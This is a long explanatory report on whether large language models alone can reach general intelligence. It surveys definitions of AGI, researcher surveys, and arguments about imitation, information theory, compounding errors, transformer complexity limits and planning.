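# Can large language models alone reach artificial general intelligence? The arguments that they cannot, and the objection that they lack original reasoning

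## What is claimed when people say that language models alone cannot reach general intelligence?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, usually built on a design called the transformer, that learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large amount of writing. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do, or learn to do, the full range of intellectual tasks that people can, though researchers define it in several ways. The companies that build LLMs have bet very large sums that better versions will lead to AGI, but many researchers think they will not. Some of these researchers mean only that making the models bigger is not enough. Others mean that the whole approach is a dead end, and much of the disagreement comes from confusing these two claims.

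### How a language model is made

Training begins with pretraining. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program compares this prediction with the token that actually follows. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability on that token: about 0.7 if the network put it at one chance in two, about 4.6 if it put it at one in a hundred. Training lowers the average penalty over the N tokens of the text,

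−(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

by nudging the network's parameters, which number in the billions or more, a small step at a time. Nobody supplies rules of grammar or a list of facts. The network acquires these to the extent that they help it predict.

The result is a bare language model, which does little except continue text. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions. Companies therefore train it further, first on sample answers and people's ratings of its replies, so that it follows instructions. They then use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model makes many attempts at problems that a program can check, such as sums with known answers or code that must pass a test. Training makes the steps of successful attempts more likely and those of failed attempts less likely. Unlike pretraining, which rewards resemblance to what people wrote,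 RLVR rewards correct answers, and nobody has to write out the solution first.

When in use, a model can also write a chain of thought, which is intermediate text before the answer. A transformer does a roughly fixed amount of computation per token, so the extra text gives it more computation and a place to keep partial results. The model can also use tools. It outputs a request to run code, search the web or call a proof checker, and the surrounding program carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. The parameters normally stay fixed throughout.

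Strictly, scaling means increasing parameters, data and computation without changing the method, but people often use the word more loosely. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that each year hardware performance per dollar grows about 1.5 times, spending on hardware grows 2.5 times, and algorithms become about three times as efficient. Together, these produce roughly tenfold annual growth in "effective compute". Only the hardware and spending gains count as scaling in the strict sense, so anyone who expects AGI to come from continued tenfold growth is also counting on researchers to keep improving the method.

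### Three claims under one slogan

The most modest claim is that scaling up pretraining will not produce AGI by itself. Nando de Freitas, then at the AI company DeepMind, took the opposite view in May 2022, declaring that it was "all about scale now". *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025), a commentary by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, quotes him and argues that scaling alone has not delivered AGI. Few people still defend the 2022 position in its pure form, since every leading company now adds reinforcement learning and long chains of thought. That shift is weaker evidence against the position than Marcus suggests. It shows that these additions were a better investment than more pretraining, but pretraining alone might still have reached AGI eventually at an absurd cost.

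A much stronger claim is that no system with an LLM at its core will reach AGI, whatever engineers build around the LLM. Bui (2025) goes further still in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* and holds that AGI cannot emerge from current neural network paradigms at any scale.

The remaining claim is that LLMs do no original reasoning. On this view, they are "stochastic parrots" that recombine patterns from their training data and must therefore fail on problems that are really new. People usually offer this as the reason LLMs cannot reach AGI, but neither claim implies the other. An LLM could reason originally and still fall short of AGI because it cannot keep learning after training. And if AGI means doing most paid work, a system that does no original reasoning might qualify.

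The best-known sceptics make different claims, and some have made different claims at different times. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in early 2025 that "just scaling up LLMs" would not lead to human-level AI (Fortune, 2025). Taken literally, that concerns only scaling, but his objection is broader. *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (Chang, 2026) cites his diagnosis that today's systems are all "System 1", the psychologists' term for fast, automatic thinking, and his proposal to build on learned world models instead. Marcus holds that scaling has failed, calls LLMs "deeply flawed imitators", and wants hybrid systems that combine several kinds of component, according to R&D World. In the same article, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, praises Marcus's case on the limits of LLMs. Sutton himself objects that a language model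 learns from what people wrote and not from the results of its own actions, which describes pretraining better than it describes RLVR. François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles to test learning from a few examples, has argued that a model which only retrieves and applies stored patterns cannot adapt to a new kind of task. Chang lists Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, among the critics of LLMs as such, but Sutskever's remarks in a November 2025 interview are closer to the modest claim that scaling the known recipe has run its course and progress again depends on research.

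On the other side, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman estimated in 2026 that he was "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI and expected to reach it within a couple of years, though with uneven abilities. His case relied on later stages of training as well as pretraining, and he valued a better pretrained model partly because it makes those later stages go faster. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has said that AGI could come as early as 2026.

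Some papers that would be labelled sceptical take a middle position, arguing that LLMs alone are insufficient for AGI but expecting them to be part of the route to it. Chang thinks LLMs are necessary and would add a layer above them that checks reasoning, keeps track of commitments and decides when to stop. *Position: Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI* (2026) accepts that scaling works but sees diminishing returns from a single ever-larger model, and looks to systems of agents.

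### What "alone" leaves out

An example shows how much the claim depends on the word "alone". Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs so that a computer can check every step. Suppose a company pretrains a model, then applies RLVR, rewarding proofs that Lean accepts. It then gives the model an open problem. The model drafts a proof, reads Lean's error message, repairs the faulty step and tries again, until Lean accepts a proof of something nobody had proved before. AI systems have already produced results with Lean-checked proofs. Genewein and colleagues mention hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from OpenAI, many with proofs in Lean.

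Whether such a proof counts against the claim that language models alone cannot do original mathematics depends on what one considers part of the model.

| What "a language model" takes in | Does the proof count against the statement? |
|---|---|
| The pretrained network only | No, because RLVR changed the network afterwards |
| The network after RLVR, with its chain of thought | Only if the model found the proof without Lean's help and Lean checked it at the end |
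| The same network, with Lean to hand while it works | Yes |
| Many copies of it, with memory, search and Lean | Yes, though the credit belongs to the whole system |

The proof checker Lean fills in some routine steps and rejects mistakes, but it does not choose a proof's line of argument. Selecting the correct attempts can still matter a great deal, because it can make a model that is right once in ten thousand attempts look brilliant when it would be useless without a checker. The number of attempts, and how different they were from one another, therefore affects how much of the reasoning one should credit to the model.

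The same success can even count for opposite sides. Francesca Rossi, a past president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), holds that deep learning alone will not reach AGI. Brodsky's *Beyond big models* reports that she would instead have a language model generate an answer and a symbolic component validate it. An LLM paired with the proof checker Lean fits that description. If that system proved a new theorem, Rossi would see a success for the hybrid approach. The theorem would also be evidence against the view that an LLM at the core spoils the system, but it would not show whether scaling pretraining is enough.

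Sceptics can reasonably object that crediting a result to the whole system also credits it with intelligence that engineers built into the scaffolding. Defenders can reply that mathematicians use paper, colleagues and referees, and nobody discounts their achievements for it. Both points have some force, and the practical remedy is to specify which components count as part of the system before the result is known. If sceptics can exclude each new component after it works, no evidence could refute their claim.

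### What counts as general intelligence

The other movable term is AGI itself. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and gave it a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simple environments get the most weight. The sum runs over all computable environments with bounded total reward. Nobody can compute K in general, so nobody can compute the score of a real system. The formula ranks agents in principle, but it doesn't set a score at which an agent counts as general.

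Definitions based on work are easier to apply. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report whose text language models largely drafted under human direction, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) mainly use a definition close to the one in OpenAI's charter: a system that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. As they point out, this leaves open which tasks qualify and how many are "most". A system could also meet this definition without much originality, because most paid work does not call for much of it.

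Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a third kind of definition in 2025, in which AGI matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten domains of ability, including reasoning, memory and perception, from a standard psychological theory of human cognition and adapted human tests to each. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57 per cent, with a severe deficit in long-term memory. Each domain counts for a tenth of the score, so a system could be superhuman at mathematics, earn no more than that tenth for it, and still fail because its memory is poor.

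Other people define general intelligence to suit their interests. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind requires all the cognitive capabilities of humans, including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists, and considers posing a breakthrough conjecture much harder than proving one, according to Fortune (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that AGI is already here, by which he meant an agent that builds a briefly successful app worth a billion dollars. Wording can make a large difference even within one survey of AI researchers, cited by Sarma and colleagues. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to deploy the machines.

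In *Nature* in 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that current LLMs already have general intelligence. Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* had made a similar claim in 2023. Chen and his co-authors start from the idea of "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", as quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* They think people are wrong to also require perfection or mastery of every field, which no individual person has, or to require that the system work as a human brain does. They use three tiers of evidence, which Johnson summarises for the University of California: ordinary conversation and literacy, expert performance such as olympiad gold medals, and revolutionary discovery. They hold that frontier models have passed the first two, and that we credit other people with general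 intelligence on much less evidence.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the long version of their reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI. They say AGI always meant robust and flexible competence in new situations, in the spirit of Legg and Hutter, whereas benchmarks isolate narrow skills and companies train their models to do well on them. They add that very different processes can produce similar outputs. For example, pigeons can learn to sort photographs by whether they show people, but nobody concludes from this that pigeons reason abstractly.

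Their point about novelty is good, but their appeal to inner processes is hard to reconcile with it, because the Legg–Hutter definition counts only what an agent achieves, not how it works inside. Their best evidence that models use a different process is also evidence about behaviour. When people and models rated news sources, people withheld judgement if the evidence was thin, while the models still gave confident ratings. That is a fault on any definition that includes reliability. Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years, but that forecast depends as much on adoption as on ability, and Sarma and colleagues note that the gains from electrifying American factories took two to four decades to appear.

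In the discussion at Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin argued more forcefully that intelligence depends on inner processes. He said that a large enough look-up table could answer any typed question without being at all intelligent, so intelligence cannot consist in behaviour. This may well be right about the concept, but it changes the sceptic's claim. If AGI requires a certain kind of inner process, LLMs could do every intellectual task that people do and still not be AGI, so the claim that they cannot reach AGI no longer predicts that they will fail at any task. Most people who dispute the matter, including investors, want to know what the systems will be able to do. This report therefore uses "AGI", without further qualification, to mean the ability to do, or learn to do, the full range of human intellectual tasks.

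Neither side of the exchange would settle all three claims, even if it were right. If Chen and colleagues are right, LLM-based systems are clearly not a dead end, but scaling up pretraining could still be insufficient, because the models that won olympiad medals had a great deal of training after pretraining. If Quattrociocchi and colleagues are right, LLMs have not reached AGI, but that doesn't settle whether they can.

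### How many researchers doubt it

The figure that sceptics cite most often comes from a survey in the report of AAAI's presidential panel on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). Of those who answered, 76 per cent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. Of the survey's 475 respondents, 67 per cent were mainly in academia and 19 per cent in corporate research, and about a fifth were students.

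Brookings gives the result as 76 per cent of 475 researchers, but fewer may have answered this question, because respondents chose which themes to answer. Slightly over 55 per cent took the questions on reasoning and 31 per cent those on robots and embodiment. The question's wording matters more. "Current AI approaches" is broader than LLMs, and "scaling up" makes this a question about doing more of the same. Someone who expects an LLM with a few new components to become AGI could honestly have answered "very unlikely". The survey therefore supports the modest claim about scaling but provides little evidence on whether LLMs are a dead end. Of those who took the reasoning questions, 62 per cent thought that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning, which may indicate what respondents had in mind. All of them answered before the report came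 out in March 2025, and therefore before the mathematical results of 2026.

The headline forecasts in the nearest later poll, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), concern when AGI will come rather than how. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the institute's panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, with 2050 as the median year if so. The poll defined AGI as a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A respondent could give the median answer while believing either that LLMs will get there or that something else will.

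### The argument in steps

Counting heads cannot replace the argument, which in its usual form is short.

1. General intelligence requires X.
2. No language model can have X.
3. Therefore no language model can reach general intelligence.

X may be original reasoning, a model of the physical world, learning that continues during use, or something else. The argument is valid in form, so any fault must lie in a premise or in a word whose meaning changes between steps. Step 1 depends on the definition of AGI. If X is an inner process and AGI is defined by what a system can do, the sceptic still has to show that no system could do those things without X.

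Step 2 must establish that language models cannot do something, and a list of failures by last year's models supports only the claim that they do not do it yet. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) usefully asks, for each requirement, whether the present approach can meet it or has a structural gap that it cannot close. "Language model" must also mean the same thing in steps 2 and 3. For instance, a network producing a single token has nowhere to write down the intermediate results of a long calculation, but a network with a chain of thought does. An argument based on that limitation therefore applies only to the single-token network, which nobody proposes to use as an AGI.

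Many sceptics then recommend another method, such as LeCun's world models or Marcus's hybrids. Steps 1 to 3 do not support that recommendation, because they could all be true even if no machine ever reaches general intelligence. The recommendation requires two further premises.

4. Some other feasible algorithm can have X.
5. That algorithm can also have whatever else general intelligence requires.
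6. Therefore another method can reach general intelligence where language models cannot.

Step 4, the comparative premise, usually goes unstated. It needs its own defence because a sceptic's reason for step 2 may apply to more than language models. If LLMs cannot reason originally because they only recombine their training data, we have to ask what a rival algorithm would work from instead. A reason that ruled out every algorithm that learns from data would also rule out learned world models, so it would give an investor no grounds for moving money from LLMs to world models.

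## Does learning to predict text, or the design of the transformer, set a ceiling?

Step 2 of that argument, the premise that no language model can have X, needs more support than a list of failures. Some sceptics therefore try to derive it from how the models work. A successful derivation would hold for every future model as well as today's. Some argue that a system trained to imitate text cannot exceed the people who wrote it. Others argue that a transformer computes too little per token or lets mistakes accumulate. Each of these arguments contains some truth, but most apply to a network that must answer immediately, without working through the problem or checking the result.

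### Parrots

In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues called a language model a "stochastic parrot", a system that stitches words together according to how they usually combine, "without any reference to meaning". Their claim was about meaning, and much of their paper was about the social harms of large models. Other people used the phrase to claim that LLMs do no original reasoning.

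In *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025) argue that a language model does more than produce the likeliest next token. Given "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", a model replies 12, though the usual continuation of "8 + 3 =" is surely 11. Their conclusion isn't quite right, because 12 is the likeliest next token after those two examples, as a defender of the parrot view could point out. But that defence undermines the parrot metaphor, because the model has to find the rule a + b + 1 and apply it to rate 12 as likeliest. "It only predicts the next token" describes the form of the output, not how much computation goes into it. Tayyar Madabushi and his colleagues still don't credit LLMs with advanced reasoning. They describe LLMs as extrapolating from training data, guided by the prompt.

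*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) argues that the parrot metaphor fitted early models but not those that write a chain of thought, because these models can learn something from their own intermediate text and a parrot cannot.

Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026) try to make the claim exact in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*. They place a task beyond a model's reach if it requires any of three things: extrapolation outside the convex hull of the training data (the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every example), causal reasoning that the learned correlations do not encode, or facts from after the training cut-off. They had an LLM produce data for an electrical experiment, a short circuit in which diodes limit the voltage, and compared these data with real measurements. The two still did not match when the LLM was given the full experimental procedure.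 In the artificial data, the three quantities in Ohm's law agreed to within about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, while in the laboratory the mismatch was about 6 × 10⁻³ ohms, because real instruments add their own noise to each reading.

This is a good way to catch faked data but a poor test of reasoning. The LLM wrote a script that simulated the circuit, and the tiny mismatch is about the size of a computer's rounding error, so the script probably calculated one quantity from the others and added no separate noise. A physicist who had never touched the apparatus could not have supplied its readings either. The convex-hull condition also has a problem. Randall Balestriero, Jerome Pesenti and Yann LeCun argued in 2021 that once data have more than about a hundred dimensions, new examples almost never fall inside the hull of the training set, even on tasks that networks do well. If so, a network will not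 necessarily fail on an example just because it lies outside the hull.

### Outplaying the teachers

The parrot claim rests on a more general principle, that an imitator cannot do better than what it imitates. Chess allows a clean test because players have numerical ratings. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to predict the next move in games from the website Lichess, written out as text. The training data did not include the rules or labels for good moves. One network was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another only on games by players rated up to 1300, and a third only on games by players rated up to 1500.

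The outcome depended on the temperature, a setting that controls how a model chooses among its options. At temperature 1, it picks each move with the probability it predicted, and near 0 it almost always picks the most probable move. Near 0, two networks, one trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and the other on games by players rated up to 1300, both played at about 1500, better than anyone whose games they were trained on.

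The explanation is a majority vote. Suppose three judges each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8 per cent of the time. With 101 such judges, the figure is about 98 per cent. A network that has learned how often weak players choose each move has in effect counted their votes, and a low temperature makes it play the most common move. Weak players blunder in different ways, so that move is seldom a blunder. Zhang and colleagues prove that, when every expert contributes equally on every input, the network cannot beat the best of them at temperature 1. They also found that the gain came mostly from a small share of positions, presumably those where one blunder decides the game.

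The network that learned from players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger players' moves are less varied, which leaves less scattered error for a vote to remove, and their measurements of move diversity are consistent with this. They also say that removing errors is not evidence of new abstract reasoning. The experiment refutes the general principle but does not show that a model can achieve much by imitation.

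Abreu, Zhang and colleagues extend the idea to facts in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025). They invented a world of fictional people and places, and simulated experts who each knew a random 20 per cent of the facts and were wrong about the rest. A small language model trained on the writings of 100 such experts answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly. About 20 experts were right about any given fact, and the other 80 gave many different wrong answers, so the right answer was the most common one even though most experts were wrong.

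Abreu and colleagues distinguish this from two other ways a model can surpass its sources. It can learn to follow whichever expert knows the subject, which works if people write more about what they know. It can also combine facts that no single expert has all of. If one person knows which country someone was born in and another knows that country's currency, a model trained on what both wrote can name the currency used where that person was born, which neither writer could do alone. Combining facts comes closest to original reasoning, though it is still a long way from producing a new theory.

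### No new information

A more mathematical argument rests on the data processing inequality. The mutual information I(X;Y) between two quantities is the number of bits by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. Let W be the world, X the text on which a model trains, and Y whatever the model then writes. If Y depends on the world only through X, then

I(W;Y) ≤ I(W;X).

The model's writing cannot contain more information about the world than the training text did.

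The theorem is beyond dispute, and it means that a model cannot work out how a coin landed if nobody recorded the toss, however long it reasons. But if the theorem ruled out original reasoning by models, it would also rule out original reasoning in mathematics. The theorems of arithmetic follow from the axioms, so even Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem would give no information to an observer with unlimited computing power.

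Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, trace the trouble to that unlimited observer. One of their examples is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself. The rules of chess and the learning method together make a short program, so classical information theory implies that the megabytes of strategy in the trained network contain almost nothing new. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure for observers whose computing time is limited. For data X and a time limit T, one looks for the program P that minimises

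|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and the second term is the expected number of further bits needed to pin down the data. The length of the best program is the "epiplexity" of the data, the amount of structure that this observer can learn from it. The remaining bits are noise as far as that observer can tell.

They tested this on cellular automata, simple rules that repeatedly update a row of black and white cells according to each cell's neighbours. They trained transformers to predict the row 48 updates later. Under rule 15, the transformers quickly learned everything because there was little to learn. Under rule 30, they failed completely because the results look random to anyone without vast computing power. Under rule 54, they kept improving as they trained and learned a good deal of structure. The three rules are equally short, so running a short program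 can produce data from which there is much to learn, even though an observer with unlimited computing power would find nothing new in it.

Imitating a text by predicting it can require abilities that nobody used in writing it. In another of their experiments, a program drew up a random table of how likely each of eight symbols was to follow each of the others, and generated a sequence from it. The network saw the sequence and only part of the table. The program had the whole table, but the network could predict well only by estimating the missing entries from the sequence so far, and it learned to do this. Finzi and colleagues quote Ilya Sutskever's comparison with a detective story, in which the author picks the murderer before planting the clues, but a reader has to solve the case to predict the name.

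These were small experiments, and Finzi and colleagues caution that learning a lot of structure doesn't guarantee that the structure will help with any particular new task. In a harder version of the hidden-information test, the computation required grew exponentially with the number of hidden bits. Solving the case would improve a model's predictions, but it may take more computation than any training run can provide.

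Even committed sceptics have dropped the argument from the inequality. In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) doubt that LLMs can improve themselves without building and testing explicit models of how things work. But they accept that the inequality cannot distinguish an LLM from a theorem prover or any other method that works from the same evidence, since it sets the same ceiling for all of them. They give the example of searching for a prize in one of 1,024 boxes. The contents of the boxes determine the prize's location, which is 10 bits of information. A searcher who has opened no boxes has 0 bits, and one who has opened half has 5.5 bits on average, so searching can greatly increase what the searcher knows without adding information to the boxes.

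Their own argument against LLMs is stronger. A new model that learns only to match an old model's output can at best become identical to it, so repeated self-imitation brings no improvement. Improvement needs some outside standard, such as the rules of a game, a proof checker or an experiment. That is correct, and RLVR supplies such a standard wherever a program can check the answer.

Zenil and colleagues also compared 26 language models with Solomonoff induction, an ideal but uncomputable method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data and favours short ones. A mixture that gives one-tenth of its weight to a basic frequency-counting code can never fall more than log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits behind that code. After 24 symbols of digit sequences generated by simple programs, the best language model was 4.5 bits behind the code and the median model was 36.5 bits behind.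 Next-token training evidently does not produce an ideal inductive reasoner. But people are not ideal reasoners either, and the models tested had at most 35 billion parameters and had to predict each digit directly.

### Errors that compound

LeCun's best-known argument starts from the fact that LLMs write one token at a time, with each token depending on those before it. Let e be the probability that any one token makes a correct answer unreachable. If the errors are independent and nothing can undo them, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. Training can reduce e but not to zero. LeCun was still calling such models "doomed" at a seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

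The formula gives alarming results even when e is one in a thousand. The right-hand column assumes the model catches and corrects 99 per cent of its errors, which lowers e to one in a hundred thousand.

| Length of answer | Chance of success, e = 0.001 | With 99% of errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 36.8% | 99.0% |
| 10,000 tokens | 0.0045%, or 1 in 22,000 | 90.5% |
| 100,000 tokens | practically zero | 36.8% |

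Correcting errors at a fixed rate allows answers to be a hundred times longer, but the chance of success still falls exponentially with length, so LeCun is right on this point. Checking work in stages does better. If the 10,000-token answer is split into ten stages of 1,000 tokens, a reliable checker can reject any faulty stage so that the model can redo it. Each stage then takes 2.7 attempts on average, so the whole answer takes about 27 attempts at a stage, compared with 22,000 attempts at the entire answer without the checks. A proof checker or a set of software tests can do this checking, but many other kinds of work have no reliable checker.

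Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but asks whether its assumptions describe the systems people run. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, reports that LeCun conceded in a 2024 interview that independence is a strong assumption. The assumption that errors are final looks even weaker. A model that makes a sign error halfway through a chain of thought can notice it, redo the calculation and still reach a correct answer. Pretraining may teach such self-correction poorly, because most published text is finished work with the mistakes removed. RLVR trains a model on its own attempts, including those in which it went wrong and recovered, so it rewards recovery directly.

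If errors did compound as LeCun's formula implies, AI agents should keep failing at long tasks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task they can complete. It pays skilled people to do self-contained tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs AI agents on the same tasks. A model's "50 per cent time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists estimates of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in late 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

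METR extended the set of tasks in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is 4,800 times as long as 30 seconds. Even if an agent needed only 100,000 tokens for such a task, an uncorrected error rate of one in a thousand tokens would make success practically impossible.

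Exponential decay may still describe any one model fairly well. The philosopher Toby Ord found in 2025 that METR's earlier results roughly fitted a constant risk of failure for each minute of human working time. If so, LeCun was right about the curve but wrong to expect the failure rate to stay high enough to matter. But most of the failures seem to come from particular things that the model cannot do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. METR runs each task six times, and on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If the risk per minute were the same for every task, GPT-5 would have a 63 per cent chance of success even on a 90-minute task, the shortest in that range, and the chance of six successes in six runs would be under 7 per cent.

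The measurements are rough. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks at the time could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. The tenfold gain from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the tenfold gain from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so some of the 4,800-fold improvement came easily.

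A more serious objection is that METR has mostly used tasks that a program can mark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) points to data from inside OpenAI and Google, where models manage much shorter tasks on messy real work. At OpenAI, the horizon for 80 per cent success also grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's chart suggests. METR's own update included some tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Compounding errors do not explain these shortcomings well, since a score for an argument, for instance, is only a few tokens long.

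### What a transformer can compute

A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers before it produces a token. In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that this limits a model that must answer in one pass to a class of problems called TC⁰, provided its arithmetic is not unrealistically precise.

A problem belongs to TC⁰ if circuits can solve it with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. The circuits may use threshold gates, which switch on when enough of their inputs are on. TC⁰ includes multiplication, division and sorting, but it probably excludes problems in which each step needs the result of the previous one.

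Suppose someone puts five different coins under five cups, rearranges the cups thousands of times and asks where each coin ended up. This problem is as hard as any in NC¹, a class of problems that contains TC⁰. If the two classes are different, no transformer that answers in one pass can solve the cup problem for shuffles of every length. Most complexity theorists believe that they are different, but no one has proved it. The popular claim that a transformer provably cannot do such things in one pass leaves out this assumption. In 2024 Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu proved a weaker limit that doesn't depend on any conjecture. They showed that for any given number of layers there is a chain of dependent steps that a transformer of that depth cannot follow unless it is also very wide.

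Both results concern inputs that grow without limit, and neither rules out a network working out a shuffle of any particular length. A network can combine neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. A thousand rearrangements take ten rounds and a million take twenty, so a deep network could in principle handle very long shuffles in one pass.

A chain of thought removes the difficulty more simply. The model writes down where the coins are after each rearrangement, which makes each step easy. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2024 that the extra tokens add little to what a transformer can solve if their number grows only as the logarithm of the input's length. If the number grows in proportion to the length, the transformer can solve the cup problem and every other problem that requires tracking a fixed number of possible states. If it can grow as any power of the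 length, the transformer can solve exactly the problems in P. Kempt and Lavie cite this work as establishing that a chain of thought lets transformers solve problems they otherwise could not. That conclusion again assumes that TC⁰ is smaller than P.

The positive results prove that suitable weights exist for somewhat idealised transformers, but not that training will find them. A sceptic can accept every theorem and still reasonably argue that real models learn bad shortcuts. That argument then depends on experiments rather than on the architecture.

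A model's working text also has a maximum length, which limits how much the model can keep track of. External memory removes this limit. In 2023 Dale Schuurmans connected an existing Google language model to a memory that a simple program read from and wrote to at the model's direction. Without any change to its weights, the model could simulate a universal Turing machine, the mathematical model of a computer that can run any program given enough time and memory. A language model with memory can therefore, in principle, run whatever program general intelligence needs, if such a program exists. This doesn't show that the model is intelligent, because some very simple devices that nobody considers intelligent are also universal.

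### Looking ahead

The remaining argument is that a transformer could represent a far-sighted plan, but next-token training doesn't teach it to make one. In principle, predicting one token at a time loses nothing, because the probability of any text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given those before it. A perfect next-token predictor would therefore write texts that need planning as often as people do, but an imperfect one may not learn to plan.

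During training, the network predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens. Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan showed in 2024 how this can go wrong. They drew a graph with several paths leading out from a centre, named the end of one path, and asked networks for the route from the centre to that end. Only the first step is hard, because it requires looking ahead to find the right path. Each later step just follows the line. Because training supplied the correct first step, the networks learned to follow lines but never learned to choose a path. When they had to find the route themselves, they did no better than guessing. They learned the task easily when asked to write the route backwards, starting from the end.

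Nagarajan, Chen Henry Wu, Charles Ding and Aditi Raghunathan (2025) applied the idea to creative work in *Roll the dice and look before you leap*. They built four toy tasks with many right answers. Two require the network to find new connections in a graph it has already learned, much as a pun or an analogy connects familiar things. In one of these, the network must name two children of the same parent and then the parent. The other two tasks require it to construct new patterns, such as a list of links that form a circle. The score is the share of outputs that are valid, differ from one another and do not appear in the training data.

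In the parent-and-children task, the sensible method is to choose a parent first and then two of its children. But the text lists the parent last, after the two children that identify it. Next-token training therefore rewards the network for inferring the parent from the children, and does little to make it choose a parent at the start. The network tends to learn separately which children go together, which takes far more examples, and to repeat pairs from its training data.

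Two remedies make the network predict several tokens together. "Teacherless" training hides the correct earlier tokens of the answer, so the network has to produce the whole answer without them. Diffusion models start from scrambled or blank text and refine all of it over several rounds. Both generally produced more original output on these tasks than next-token training did. The third remedy changes the source of randomness. Models usually produce varied answers through a higher temperature, which adds randomness to each token separately. Nagarajan and colleagues instead put a random string before each training example and a new one before each test. The networks then gave varied answers even when they always chose the most probable token, and they did about as well as they did with a higher temperature, sometimes better.

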